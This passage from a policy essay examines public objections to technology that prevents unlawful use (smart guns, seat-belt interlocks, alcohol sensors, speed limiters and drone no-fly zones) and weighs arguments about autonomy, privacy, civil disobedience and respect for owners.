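The Maryland board draws a similar conclusion about supply, noting that companies became more active at about the time New Jersey changed its law. But phone makers had made fingerprint and face sensors small and cheap in the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show that the earlier version of the law had deterred companies.

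Opposition to the mandate weakened much less than the burden it placed on gun buyers. The 2019 law doesn't take handguns away from anyone. The gun blog The Truth About Guns acknowledged that the law left buyers a choice and said it might bring more money into smart-gun development. But NRA-ILA (2019) accused legislators of forcing smart guns onto the market. Scott Bach, who led New Jersey's main gun-owners' association, told The Blaze that the state was "swapping one failed mandate for another" and accused legislators of using the law to ban everything else.

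Bach's second complaint can fit the cost-tracking claim. Someone who expects a mild mandate to lead to a ban is still objecting to the cost of a ban. New Jersey had already passed one such law. If fear of a ban explains the opposition, a binding promise never to restrict ordinary handguns should remove most of it. Under the NRA's stated principle, it would not, because the state would still be telling shops what to sell. No legislature has made such a promise, and it would be hard to make one that the next legislature couldn't repeal.

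Kloepfer's decision gives some idea of how strong the opposition is. New Jersey's law could have put the Biofire gun in every gun shop in the state, but the company chose to stay out. Kloepfer admitted that Biofire was years away from being able to supply shops, which may be part of the reason.

Supporters of smart guns disagree about mandates too. Giffords, a gun-control group, describes New Jersey's law as an incentive that would promote the technology. Margot Hirsch, whose foundation funds smart-gun development, told The Trace that the law was well-intentioned but had failed, and that even the revised version was an obstacle.

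### The right to bear arms

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the right of the people to keep and bear arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. It struck down Washington, DC's handgun ban and its rule that any gun kept at home be dismantled or locked.

*Heller* supports both sides of the argument about smart guns. The Court objected to Washington, D.C.'s locking rule because it left people unable to defend themselves at home. A gun that recognised its owner instantly would not do that, so this objection weakens as the technology improves. But the Court also held that the city could not justify banning handguns by letting people keep rifles. Opponents could make the same argument against a state that banned ordinary handguns and allowed smart ones, however well the smart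 ones worked. New Jersey's 2002 mandate never took effect, so no court had to decide the question.

An owner can also value an ordinary gun because firing it requires nobody's permission. Even a smart gun that never failed would have to identify its owner before it fired. Many people would not mind this in a gun they chose to buy, but might resent it if the law gave them no other choice, much as a driver might resent a court-ordered interlock.

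### Why nobody sells a gun that works only at home

Supporters of location-limited guns argue that such guns could be used for most lawful self-defence but not for most crime. A shopkeeper could still shoot an armed robber in the shop, but a robber could not use the same kind of gun there. The gun would be useless in a drive-by shooting, and a thief would have little reason to steal it.

In 1984, a gun that worked only at home could have been an attractive compromise. Washington and Chicago prevented most residents from acquiring handguns, and such a gun might have persuaded those cities to allow some home defence. After *Heller*, and a 2010 ruling that extended it to states and cities, residents could keep an ordinary handgun at home, so a location-limited gun no longer offered them anything extra.

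The legal case for a mandate weakened further in 2022, when the Supreme Court held in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* that the right to bear arms extends to carrying a handgun in public for self-defence. A law that allowed only handguns that work at home and nowhere else would take away that right, even if the location technology worked perfectly. For example, a woman who carries a pistol because a former partner is stalking her may need it most on the way to work.

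People can have a legal right without being able to use it in practice. *How New Jersey Has Managed to Ignore Bruen* (Knighton, 2026) argues that the state still applies subjective standards to gun permits. Even if a state resists the Bruen ruling, the legal objection to a home-only mandate remains.

The constitutional problem applies to mandates and doesn't explain why nobody sells location-locked guns to willing buyers. A simpler explanation is that most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Unlike a fingerprint lock, which protects the buyer's own children, a location lock mainly protects strangers whom the buyer never meant to shoot. Few people will pay more for a gun that does less, so location locks have always depended on a law restricting ordinary guns. That law would also have to deal with the hundreds of millions of guns Americans already own.

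A location lock also fails to prevent many of the deaths that worry gun owners most. The Trace cites almost 700 children injured or killed in accidental shootings each year, and roughly 25,000 gun suicides. Many of these shootings happen at home, where Martin's gun would still fire. A fingerprint lock could stop a child or a suicidal teenager from firing it.

Buyers don't seem to mind a gun that is useful only at home if they get something in return. The Biofire gun is too large and heavy to carry comfortably, and in 2025 the company sold no holster for it. The Maryland board considers it suitable mainly for home defence and target practice. The gun's owners have accepted almost the same practical limit as Martin's, but they can still take it elsewhere if they need to.

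*Bruen* leaves more room for a gun that works nearly everywhere and locks only in a few places. The Court accepted that governments can ban guns from "sensitive places" such as courthouses, and *Heller* had already mentioned schools. The gun in the 2000 patent could store a list of those places. If the lock were perfectly accurate, an owner with no right to carry a gun into a school would lose no lawful use there, except in a rare emergency when the law would excuse firing it.

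## What happened to objections to limits built into cars and drones?

Guns that lock only in courthouses and schools exist mostly in patents. Cars and drones provide better evidence because companies have sold millions of them with working limits. In 1974 Americans objected strongly to cars that wouldn't start until they buckled their seat belts, but most now tolerate seat belt chimes. The largest drone maker enforced no-fly zones for more than a decade, then replaced them with warnings.

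### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s, only 12 to 15 per cent of Americans wore their seat belts. From 1972, NHTSA made carmakers choose between automatic protection, such as air bags, and a buzzer and light that came on when someone in a front seat was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by buckling the belt behind them or knotting it so that it could not retract.

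NHTSA's next device was harder to fool. From August 1973, new cars without automatic protection had to have an ignition interlock. As the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains, the engine would start only if someone sat down first and then fastened the belt, so buckling it before getting in no longer worked.

The interlock also blocked many harmless uses. Drivers could not warm up the engine or move the car a few metres along the driveway without buckling up. The seat sensors were unreliable too, and a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could register as an unbelted passenger.

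The seat-belt interlock increased belt use. Observers at 138 sites in six urban areas found that 59 per cent of drivers in 1974 cars were belted, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 cars that had only the buzzer. A study of 19 cities found rates of 67 and 28 per cent. The gains shrank as owners disconnected the system. In an earlier test with rental cars, the interlock had not done significantly better than the buzzer in statistical terms, but a third of the drivers said they would disconnect either one in their own car. So the interlock's advantage seems to have come from being harder to defeat.

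Public anger was intense. Jerry Mashaw, who co-wrote a history of American car-safety regulation, says Congress received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor. *Auto Seat Belts*, a column on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, makes several of the complaints. It calls the dashboard light "harmless and probably helpful" and the buzzer obnoxious, but objects to "the long hand of government denying my ability to start my car". It blames "Big Brother in Washington" for adding $100 (more than $600 today) to the price of a car. It also argues that people who don't wear belts endanger only themselves, while drunk drivers kill other people.

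Engineers could have reduced the price and the false refusals. The argument about endangering only oneself is one of principle, and it would apply equally to a cheap interlock that worked perfectly. The column doesn't show which complaint mattered most to its author, let alone to the people who wrote to Congress.

The House overwhelmingly passed a ban on compulsory interlocks, according to Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974), and the ban became law in October 1974, little more than a year after the requirement took effect. The law also stopped NHTSA from requiring a buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. Owners wanted to get rid of the interlocks they already had, and when Senator Thomas Eagleton asked about the rules for disconnecting them, NHTSA replied that it had none. The agency replaced the interlock, which had worked, with a short chime and light, which had no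 measurable effect in a test with rental cars in Phoenix. In that test, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those without it.

Stronger reminders returned around 2000, when Ford voluntarily introduced one that chimed and flashed on and off for up to five minutes. An early study found that it raised belt use by 7 per cent. In interviews that NHTSA conducted for the 2004 report, nearly two-thirds of part-time belt users found such reminders acceptable, according to the National Academies. More than 85 per cent of all interviewees thought a transmission lock would be effective, but fewer than half found it acceptable. In 2012 Congress dropped the eight-second limit but kept the ban on compulsory interlocks. In January 2025 NHTSA issued a rule requiring front-seat warnings that continue until people buckle up.

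The response has been milder partly because a chime never leaves anyone stranded, and partly because few drivers now hear it for long. In 1974 an interlock forced about 85 of every 100 drivers to buckle up when they normally didn't. About 91 per cent of Americans in front seats now wear belts, so a reminder bothers only about nine in 100. Better belts helped, but the National Academies credit most of the increase in belt use up to 2004 to state laws and police enforcement. The burden therefore fell mainly because people's habits changed, and the same laws may also have changed what people thought a government could reasonably ask of them.

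A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) separates these explanations a little better. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that about 80 per cent of participants would accept an interlock on the gearshift, but only 32 per cent favoured one on the ignition. Both force people to wear a belt before driving, but the gearshift version lets them start the engine first, which removes some of the false refusals of 1974. The comparison isn't exact, since accepting a device is easier than favouring it, but it suggests that much of the resistance was to the inconvenience rather than to being made to wear a belt.

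If so, the ban has outlasted many of the problems that led to it. Sensors are better and most people buckle up anyway, but NHTSA still can't require an interlock. The National Academies found in 2004 that memories of the 1970s still made carmakers and regulators cautious. A badly designed restriction can therefore make a better one harder to introduce decades later.

### Alcohol sensors and the "kill switch"

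In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require another device that could stop a car from moving. It must passively monitor how someone drives, measure their blood alcohol, or do both, and "prevent or limit" driving if it detects impairment. NHTSA had until November 2024 to issue a final rule, but the law allows up to three more years if the agency can't yet write a standard that meets the usual legal requirements. Carmakers would have at least two years to comply after the rule is issued. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026) is right that the requirement won't take effect in 2027.

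NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000, but Fix reported in late October 2026 that the agency had not proposed a rule. Apart from the sensors' error rates, NHTSA describes two practical obstacles. First, a carmaker has to know for certain whether a car will pass the test, so the agency needs a repeatable substitute for a drunk driver. It has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car has a breath or touch sensor to try it on. Second, the agency has to decide what a car should do if it detects alcohol while moving, because stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

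Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, is more optimistic. Its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) says the technology "already exists today", but only prototypes exist.

Opponents have tried several times to stop the rule. In November 2023 the House rejected an amendment to cut off its funding, and in January 2026 it rejected another by 268 votes to 164. According to The Floridian's *Killswitch Engage*, 57 Republicans voted to keep the funding. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee adopted a similar amendment from two Republicans and a Democrat, under which the transport secretary "may study" the technology instead. Roy's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (2026) and Burlison's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (2026) proposed repealing the mandate outright. In July Representative Scott Perry promoted a separate repeal bill, the No Kill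 Switches in Cars Act.

The whole House voted in January but only a committee voted in June, so the difference between the two results doesn't show a change of mind. The June tally of 34 to 27, reported in Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026), is for the entire transport and housing spending bill, so it doesn't measure opposition to the sensor. The sensor also hadn't changed much between the votes, so they provide little evidence about whether objections depend on cost.

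Opponents object for different reasons, and a better sensor would answer only some of them. The Reason Foundation argues in *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* that passive sensors can't yet reliably tell impaired drivers from sober ones, which a better sensor would fix. Perry objects to the cost and the loss of privacy (McGreevy 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*). Representative Michael Cloud, a sponsor of the June amendment, told Breitbart that public money should not pay for a system that "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect" (Moran 2026, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*). The young man whom Lessig saw held against a wall had the same complaint. A more accurate sensor would not answer it, because the sensor would still check everyone.

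Cloud also said that every driver could become "a node for data gathering". Calling the technology a "kill switch" adds the fear that cars could be disabled remotely, a fear that smart guns also raised. MADD (2026) replies that the law doesn't authorise remote shutdown, tracking or the sharing of drivers' data, but the law's definition of the technology doesn't prohibit them either. A carmaker could keep the readings unless NHTSA's rule or some other law prevented it.

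MADD has offered to work with any member of Congress on privacy protections, which could help test why members object to the rule. If Congress required cars to erase each reading and banned any remote connection to the sensor, members who objected only to surveillance should stop trying to block the rule, while those who object to checking innocent drivers should continue.

Schlafly's column distinguishes harming oneself from harming others, which would favour the alcohol sensor over the belt interlock. Continuing opposition to the sensor suggests that some people dislike a lock on everyone's car even when it protects other people. But in the *Statement by Chris Swonger* (2023), the head of the Distilled Spirits Council, which represents liquor companies, applauded the House for protecting the sensor rule. An accurate sensor would stop people from driving drunk without stopping them from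 drinking, so a liquor company can support it more easily than a broad restriction on alcohol.

### Speed limiters

Intelligent speed assistance compares a car's speed with the local limit, which it gets from a digital map, a camera that reads road signs, or both. The European Union has required it in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Carmakers can choose a warning sound, a vibrating pedal, a pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot, or automatic speed control. Drivers can always override the system by pressing harder on the accelerator. They can also switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

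The European Parliament approved the rules in 2019 by 578 votes to 30, as part of a package that included automatic emergency braking. The package also requires carmakers to make new cars easy to fit with an alcohol interlock, though it doesn't require the interlock itself. This resembles Lessig's law requiring every computer to be built so that the worm can get in. A sober driver may never notice the requirement, but it makes interlocks cheaper to impose later.

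The override reduces the cost of a false refusal, such as when the map is out of date or a driver needs to accelerate out of danger. It also gives up much of the safety benefit. A British research project tested limiters that drivers could override on 79 people over several months. It estimated how far three systems would reduce injury crashes if every car had them:

- a warning only: about 3 per cent
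- a limiter that drivers can override: about 12 per cent
- a limiter that they can't override: about 29 per cent

By these estimates, letting drivers override the limiter removes 17 of the 29 percentage points of benefit, or nearly 60 per cent. Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten, who analysed the trial, found that people tended to override the limiter on the roads where it was most needed, and that the drivers who stood to benefit most were the most likely to do so. The estimates for all cars are projected from changes in speed, not from crash counts.

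New York City has tried speed limiters on its own vehicles. An evaluation published in 2024 found that vehicles with limiters spent 64 per cent less time going more than 11 mph over the speed limit. Private drivers might not slow down as much, because they have more freedom than city employees to tamper with their vehicle or choose a different one.

American states have generally chosen stricter limiters for fewer people. Since July 2026, Virginia judges have been able to order one for someone convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 mph. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Bill Requires Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers’ Cars* (2025) described the order as compulsory, but later reports say that judges decide. At a demonstration described in WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* (2026), the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor and the car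 stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. Washington state's law takes effect in January 2029. Drivers will pay for the device and can override it three times a month, according to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers.

Washington, D.C., had the first law requiring speed limiters in offenders' cars, and Maryland passed one in 2026. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 13 states considering such bills by May (*Hard Stops for Super Speeders*, 2026). Georgia's governor vetoed one in 2025.

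In California, a mild measure for all drivers failed while a much stricter one for a few moved forward. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill to put speed assistance in every new car, and in 2026 the state assembly took up a narrower bill for extreme speeders, according to BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices* (2026). By the time the 2024 bill reached Newsom, it required only a warning when a driver went more than 10 mph over the limit. Newsom's stated reason for the veto was that states should not create a patchwork of vehicle standards, not that warnings were intrusive.

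The same limiter can burden two people very differently. Patrick Hope, who sponsored Virginia's law, told Governing that the limiter was an alternative to jail or a suspended licence. It lets someone who would otherwise lose their licence keep driving to work, but only restricts a driver with a clean record. A limiter may also protect the public better than a suspension, since some research suggests that 75 per cent of people with suspended licences keep driving.

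Restricting only convicted drivers leaves most of the danger in place. In American crash records, fewer than a tenth of drunk drivers in fatal crashes had a drunk-driving conviction in the previous five years, so even a perfect interlock, used by every driver for five years after a conviction, would have missed more than nine-tenths of them. Speed limiters required only for people convicted of driving at 100 mph would probably leave a similar gap, because many people who crash while speeding have no such conviction.

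A simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose 1 per cent of drivers qualify for a limiter and they cause 10 per cent of 10,000 speeding deaths a year. If there are 200 million drivers and the limiters work perfectly:

| Who gets a limiter | Drivers restricted | Deaths prevented | Drivers restricted per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 million | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Convicted speeders | 2 million | 1,000 | 2,000 |

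Limiting only convicted speeders burdens a tenth as many people for each life saved, but leaves 9,000 deaths. The cost-tracking claim can therefore explain why people prefer this policy without assuming that they care about guilt. But the preference also fits Rich's view that a conviction justifies limiting a driver's liberty.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking whether people support limiters for young men with clean records, who crash more often than other drivers. If people supported limiters for a group of these men as dangerous as the convicted speeders, they would be responding mainly to risk. If they supported limiters only for the convicted speeders, guilt would matter to them regardless of how many lives were saved.

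### No-fly zones in drones

DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, began building no-fly zones around airports into its products in 2013. It added more in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crashed on the White House lawn, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. The zones came to include power plants and government buildings, and the system could recognise temporary restrictions around emergencies such as wildfires. DJI did this voluntarily, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, did not require drones to block flights.

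The limits mainly burdened pilots who had permission to fly. A surveyor whom the FAA had authorised to work near an airport might also have to ask DJI to unlock the zone. Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS*, a guide for people who make maps with drones, explains the procedure. These false refusals happened because DJI's map marked where flying was usually forbidden, but the drone had no record of who had permission. Inaccurate satellite positioning did not cause them.

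DJI stopped blocking most of these flights in Europe in 2024 and in the United States in January 2025. Its apps now mark the American zones with FAA data and warn pilots who approach them. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) notes that a pilot can bypass the warning.

DJI (2025) said the American change followed the European one and fitted the FAA's aims for Remote ID, a system in which a drone broadcasts its identity and position during flight. It said the no-fly system had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool" and that the change "gives back control to operators". The claim that the system was only educational is hard to reconcile with drones that could not enter a zone without an unlock. But Remote ID gave the authorities a better way to find pilots after an illegal flight, so DJI was in effect moving from prevention to deterrence. The company was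 also facing a possible American ban over security concerns, and people online suspected a political motive. DJI denied this in Digital Camera World's *DJI says dropping a drone safety feature in the US*.

On 9 January, four days before DJI removed the American blocks, a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Critics of the change cited the collision as evidence that some pilots won't obey rules. Because the blocks were still in place, it is better evidence that the old system missed some illegal flights. Engadget reported that the drone may not have been broadcasting its Remote ID, which would have left the FBI to find the pilot by other means.

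American rules still make the pilot responsible. Most drones must broadcast Remote ID, and a pilot needs the FAA's permission to fly in controlled airspace, such as near a busy airport. European rules require many new drones to have "geo-awareness", which warns the pilot about restricted zones but doesn't have to stop the drone.

DJI had already built the zones, and most hobbyists had little reason to fly in them, so keeping them would have been a fairly small burden. But DJI had to maintain the maps and deal with annoyed customers, while most of the benefit went to people in aircraft and on the ground. No American law required DJI to keep the zones. A restriction that imposes little burden can still be dropped if the people who benefit from it don't control it.

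This doesn't refute the cost-tracking claim, because DJI's explanation gives little sign that moral objections forced the change. Public criticism afterwards came largely from people who thought the drones should still have limits.

| Case | What changed technically | Objections before | Objections after | Did they follow cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Interlock gave way to a short chime, then to longer reminders | Inconvenience, price, "Big Brother" | Milder for reminders; the ban on compulsory interlocks remains | Largely, but habits and laws also changed |
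| Alcohol sensors | Prototypes improved; none yet meets the mandate | Errors, privacy, price, treating everyone as a suspect | Much the same | Not yet testable |
| Speed limiters | Maps and cameras made local limits enforceable | Loss of control; rules that bind careful drivers | Fewer when drivers can override or only offenders are restricted | Partly; guilt may matter too |
| Drone no-fly zones | Blocking gave way to warnings and Remote ID | Extra permission for lawful flights | Critics wanted the blocks back | Weak test; DJI relaxed a cheap restriction |

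## Which objections would remain if no lawful use were ever blocked?

The seat-belt interlock of 1974, the first smart guns and DJI's no-fly zones all blocked some lawful uses, so it is hard to tell whether people objected to the restrictions themselves or to their faults. If restrictions had no such faults, a lock that disables guns in schools would never stop a lawful shot, and an alcohol sensor would never stop a driver who is under the limit. No data would leave the device, and owners would pay nothing for it. Anyone who still objected would have to have some other reason.

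Two problems would remain even if a lock never blocked a lawful use. Some people would still get around the lock, since one that allows every lawful use may not stop every unlawful one. The lock could also block uses that are unlawful but harmless. For example, a perfect speed limiter would slow down a driver who could safely exceed the limit.

### Rich's list of costs

In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich describes the burdens an impossibility structure can place on the people it restricts and on society. Most of these burdens shrink if the structure never blocks a lawful use, but only expense disappears completely.

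| Cost on Rich's list | With a perfect lock | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Shrinks | People keep every lawful choice but lose the choice to break the law |
| Privacy | Shrinks to almost nothing | No data leave the device, though a passenger can see that the car won't start |
| Bodily integrity | Stays | It depends on the sensor, not on its accuracy |
| Expense | Vanishes | The assumption removes it |
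| Imperfection | Shrinks | False refusals end, but some offenders evade the lock or switch to another offence |
| The law's educational function | Stays | Courts have fewer offenders to punish in public |
| Beneficial lawbreaking | Shrinks | The lock allows emergencies that the law excuses, but not protest |
| Stifled debate about the rule | Stays | Enforcement happens out of sight |

People could still object that a device intrudes on the body, however well it worked. Rich treats a breath tube as a fairly minor intrusion and the infrared light of a touch sensor as almost none. But a drug that everyone had to take to suppress criminal urges would be extremely intrusive, even if it were free and worked perfectly. Rich also thinks that making people do something, such as blow into a tube, intrudes on them more than merely stopping them, so a passive sensor is less intrusive in this respect.

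Rich expects a few people the lock stops from driving drunk to take other drugs that the sensor doesn't detect, though far fewer than now drive drunk. Police might also lose interest in drunk driving once it became rare, and the most determined offenders would then face little risk of arrest. These practical drawbacks are decisive against a lock only if they are worse than the crashes it prevents.

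Keeping all data inside the device protects privacy but makes the lock harder to check. Rich wants an alcohol sensor to keep a record of its operation, so that a driver whom it wrongly stopped could seek a remedy. Even if a sensor never wrongly stopped anyone, nobody could confirm that without records. The car could store the record and let only the owner release it, which in most cases would protect privacy and still allow the sensor to be checked.

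### The freedom to do wrong

A person who can't steal deserves no credit for not stealing. If a right choice has moral value only when a wrong one was possible, a lock takes something valuable even from people who would have behaved well. In the newspaper column *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*, Rich argues that making moral decisions is part of being an adult and a citizen, and that removing the wrong choices "treats us like children".

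Burk and Gillespie (2006), in *Autonomy and Morality in DRM and Anti-Circumvention Law*, make a similar argument about digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that stop people from copying music, films and books. They borrow the philosopher Herbert Morris's contrast between punishment and treatment. A criminal court that punishes people shows them a kind of respect, because it holds them responsible for their choices. If the court instead finds an offender too ill to choose, it does not show this respect, and the state may treat the person without consent. Burk and Gillespie think DRM resembles such treatment, because it blocks copying whether or not the user could have resisted the temptation.

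Another objection is that a lock removes occasions for people to support the law's authority by choosing to obey it. Someone who could pocket a chocolate bar and decides not to gives the law against theft a little support, and can see other customers doing the same.

Even if devices had perfect locks, people would still have plenty of chances to do wrong. A man whose gun won't fire at his neighbour can still lie to the neighbour, steal from him or attack him with a knife.

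Locks would also leave many good choices intact. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who does something for his own reasons, unaware that someone else is ready to make him do it if he wavers. The man still seems responsible for what he does, since the other person never intervenes. Similarly, a driver who takes a taxi home after four drinks because driving would endanger people deserves credit whether or not the car would have started.

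The comparison is weaker once people know about the lock and rely on it. Rich points out that someone with no wish to break the law can stop being careful if a lock will prevent any mistake. A driver might have several drinks, then see whether the car starts. That driver does no harm, but has stopped asking whether it is safe to drive, and may be out of practice when borrowing an older car without a lock. Rich also suggests that people may come to see an act as "not done" when hardly anyone can do it. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

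Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, imagines a "moral Shangri-La" where drugs, street lighting and shop layouts make it easy for everyone to behave well. People there might stop discovering new values or noticing new kinds of harm, since moral struggle sometimes leads to such progress. For example, nurses who feel unable to do what they think is right sometimes become whistleblowers, though their distress can also leave them numb or make them think about quitting. Frank rejects the idea that moral struggle is valuable because it drives progress. That answers only part of the objection, since choosing rightly might be valuable even if it led to no progress. Frank also assumes that the technology gets morality right, but a device lock would enforce the law even if the law were wrong.

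The victim's interests provide a stronger reply. If a police officer knocks a knife out of an attacker's hand, hardly anyone would say that the officer has wronged the attacker by removing a chance to choose better. Mendlow argues more generally in *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?* that the state may punish a kind of act only if it may also use force to stop it. On this view, if the state may jail people for driving drunk, it may also stop them from doing so. Ferzan (2011) similarly argues in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* that someone who has begun to commit a crime gives the state a right to intervene, much as an attacker gives the victim a right to self-defence.

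These arguments make it hard to claim a right to the opportunity to do wrong. But the officer who stopped the stabbing was responding to an attack, and had not followed the attacker for ten years in case he picked up a knife. The arguments therefore don't show that the state may put a lock in every car before the drivers have begun to do anything wrong.

People seem to want some room to commit minor offences. Rich notes complaints that speed traps and red-light cameras are unfair because they work too well, and some American jurisdictions have banned them. Voters may accept a strict law because they expect the police to ignore most violations. American statutes have made it a crime to dye rabbits or keep a library book too long, and few people would want a machine to prevent every case. Legislators could answer this objection by rewriting the law. If they want to forbid only speeds above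 80 miles an hour, they can set the limiter at 80.

### Rich's verdict on drunk driving

Rich calls drunk driving "low hanging fruit" for perfect prevention. Nobody can commit the offence without a machine, the law defines it largely by a measurement, and it kills thousands of people a year. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* quotes the 2012 article in which Rich wrote that completely preventing strict-liability offences, which people can commit without a guilty state of mind, is permissible and may be good policy. Drunk driving is one of these offences. For most other crimes, including murder and robbery, Rich thought that perfect prevention would threaten freedom of thought too much.

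The objection that prevention interferes with freedom of thought applies to some technologies more than others. A drug that removed violent urges would act on the mind, but a lock that keeps a gun from firing in a school leaves the owner free to think anything, even though many of the crimes it prevents require intent. A gun that assessed its owner's intentions, like the one Bringsjord and colleagues proposed, falls between the two, because it would monitor thoughts without changing them. Mendlow offers a clearer distinction, based on a right to mental integrity that forbids others to manipulate a person's mind directly and by force, which neither a gun lock nor an alcohol sensor does.

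Rich recommends setting the sensor's threshold slightly below the legal limit. The DADSS programme aimed to measure blood alcohol to within 0.0003 percentage points near the limit. With that precision, a car that would not start at readings of 0.0797 per cent or higher would stop everyone at or above 0.08. It would also stop some lawful drivers, with true levels as low as 0.0794. Rich accepts this because even a legal amount of alcohol makes driving more dangerous. Stopping a car from starting does not convict the driver, so the old legal maxim that it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person does not directly apply.

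Rich is less certain in the newspaper column, observing that strict liability suggests strong disapproval of drunk driving, yet Americans do it more than 100 million times a year, so perhaps they regard it as one of the risks that come with freedom. Rich leaves the question open and insists only that the sensor work transparently. Overall, Rich supports the sensor with qualifications that don't depend on a right to drive drunk.

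### When breaking the law is right

One objection is that some lawbreaking saves lives. Rich gives the example of a man over the alcohol limit who is the only person available to drive his pregnant wife to hospital. Courts sometimes excuse such acts under the defence of necessity. If that makes the drive lawful, a perfect sensor would allow it, and the objection disappears. A real sensor would need an emergency override, but Rich worries that drunk people would judge emergencies poorly. A sensor without an override would give the man a reason to stay sober near the due date.

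A perfect DRM lock would permit all lawful copying, such as copying a clip for a film review. Burk and Gillespie point out that whether a copyright exception covers a copy can depend on the copy's context and consequences, which a judge considers after someone has made it. The lock would therefore have to predict the judge's ruling, just as a gun that allowed only lawful self-defence would have to predict a jury's verdict.

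Even a lock that perfectly predicted which uses were lawful would stop people from breaking a law because it is unjust. Suppose that in 1955 the bus seats in Montgomery, Alabama, had folded away whenever a black passenger sat where segregation law forbade it. The seats would have blocked nothing that the law allowed, but Rosa Parks could not have refused to give hers up. Burk and Gillespie cite protesters in the United States and South Africa who broke segregation laws and accepted the consequences.

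Courts, too, sometimes get to rule on a bad law because someone has broken it. Rich cites the convictions of Richard and Mildred Loving, which led the Supreme Court to strike down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in 1967, and those of two men in Texas, which led it to strike down that state's ban on gay sex in 2003.

But people can challenge a law without breaking it. Dick Heller, whose case ended Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban, had applied to register a pistol to keep at home, and sued when the city refused. The owner of a locked device could also sue, and would have good evidence that the device had stopped them. A lawsuit still depends on judges who are willing to listen, and protest is partly a way to change the minds of judges and the public.

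Fallon (2024), in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, argues that law, politics and morals need a small amount of lawbreaking to develop. Cannabis seems to be an example. Millions of Americans smoked it illegally for decades before states began to legalise it, and their friends and neighbours could see how much harm it did. If a perfect restriction had stopped them, voters would have had much less experience to go on.

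People may also stop arguing about a rule when they no longer see anyone enforce it. Trials are public, and an unjust one can cause an outcry. Rich warns that people may not notice that a device has removed an option, or may not realise that the government was responsible. A dashboard message naming the law would help, but it would attract less attention than a trial.

The strength of the objection that device restrictions prevent civil disobedience depends on the law being enforced. Hardly anyone needs to fire a gun in a school or drive drunk to expose an injustice, but a lock on copying documents or sending messages could block the protest itself.

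### Respect for owners

Representative Cloud complained that an alcohol sensor treats every law-abiding driver as a suspect. A perfect sensor would still check everyone, so the complaint would apply even if sober drivers never noticed the check. Burk and Gillespie describe a slightly different insult to owners who have also done nothing to deserve a restriction. It treats them as weak rather than guilty, as a parent treats a child by locking up the cookies.

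Rich replies that a lock that only prevents crime punishes nobody, and so treats nobody like a criminal. It also singles nobody out, whereas police have to choose whom to stop and often stop innocent people, which the legal scholar Sherry Colb calls "targeting harm". At sobriety checkpoints, officers arrest only about 1% of the drivers they stop, and critics object that police can place the checkpoints in poor neighbourhoods. An alcohol sensor would check a judge and a teenager in the same way, and the young man whom Lessig saw police holding against a wall might well prefer that kind of check.

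Ordinary locks pose a problem for the argument from respect. If a locked device insults its owner, a locked shop door should insult everyone who walks past. Burk and Gillespie answer that people need books, music and information to develop as individuals and take part in democracy, so denying access to these is worse than denying access to physical goods. With that answer, the argument still applies to DRM, but it is much less useful to opponents of locks on guns and cars.

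A better answer might be that a shop door protects the shopkeeper's property, while a compulsory lock controls the owner's own. But people also accept limits on things they own. A microwave oven won't run with its door open, and nobody feels accused. The oven's lock prevents accidents, whereas a lock that disables guns in schools exists because some gun owners might be murderers. People who feel insulted by the gun lock are responding to that reason, which better engineering would not change.

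Pruss (2013), in *Kantian reflections on making tools less useful*, starts from Kant's idea that we should treat people as ends in themselves. A company that works to make its product less adaptable, such as by locking a camera's operating system, gets in the way of whatever its customers might want to do. Pruss sees a strong moral presumption against this, but it covers only aims that are "not immoral", and weighty reasons can override it. Pruss finds locked software much easier to justify in a car or a pacemaker, where lives are at stake, than in a camera. The presumption would hardly count against a lock that blocked only serious crimes.

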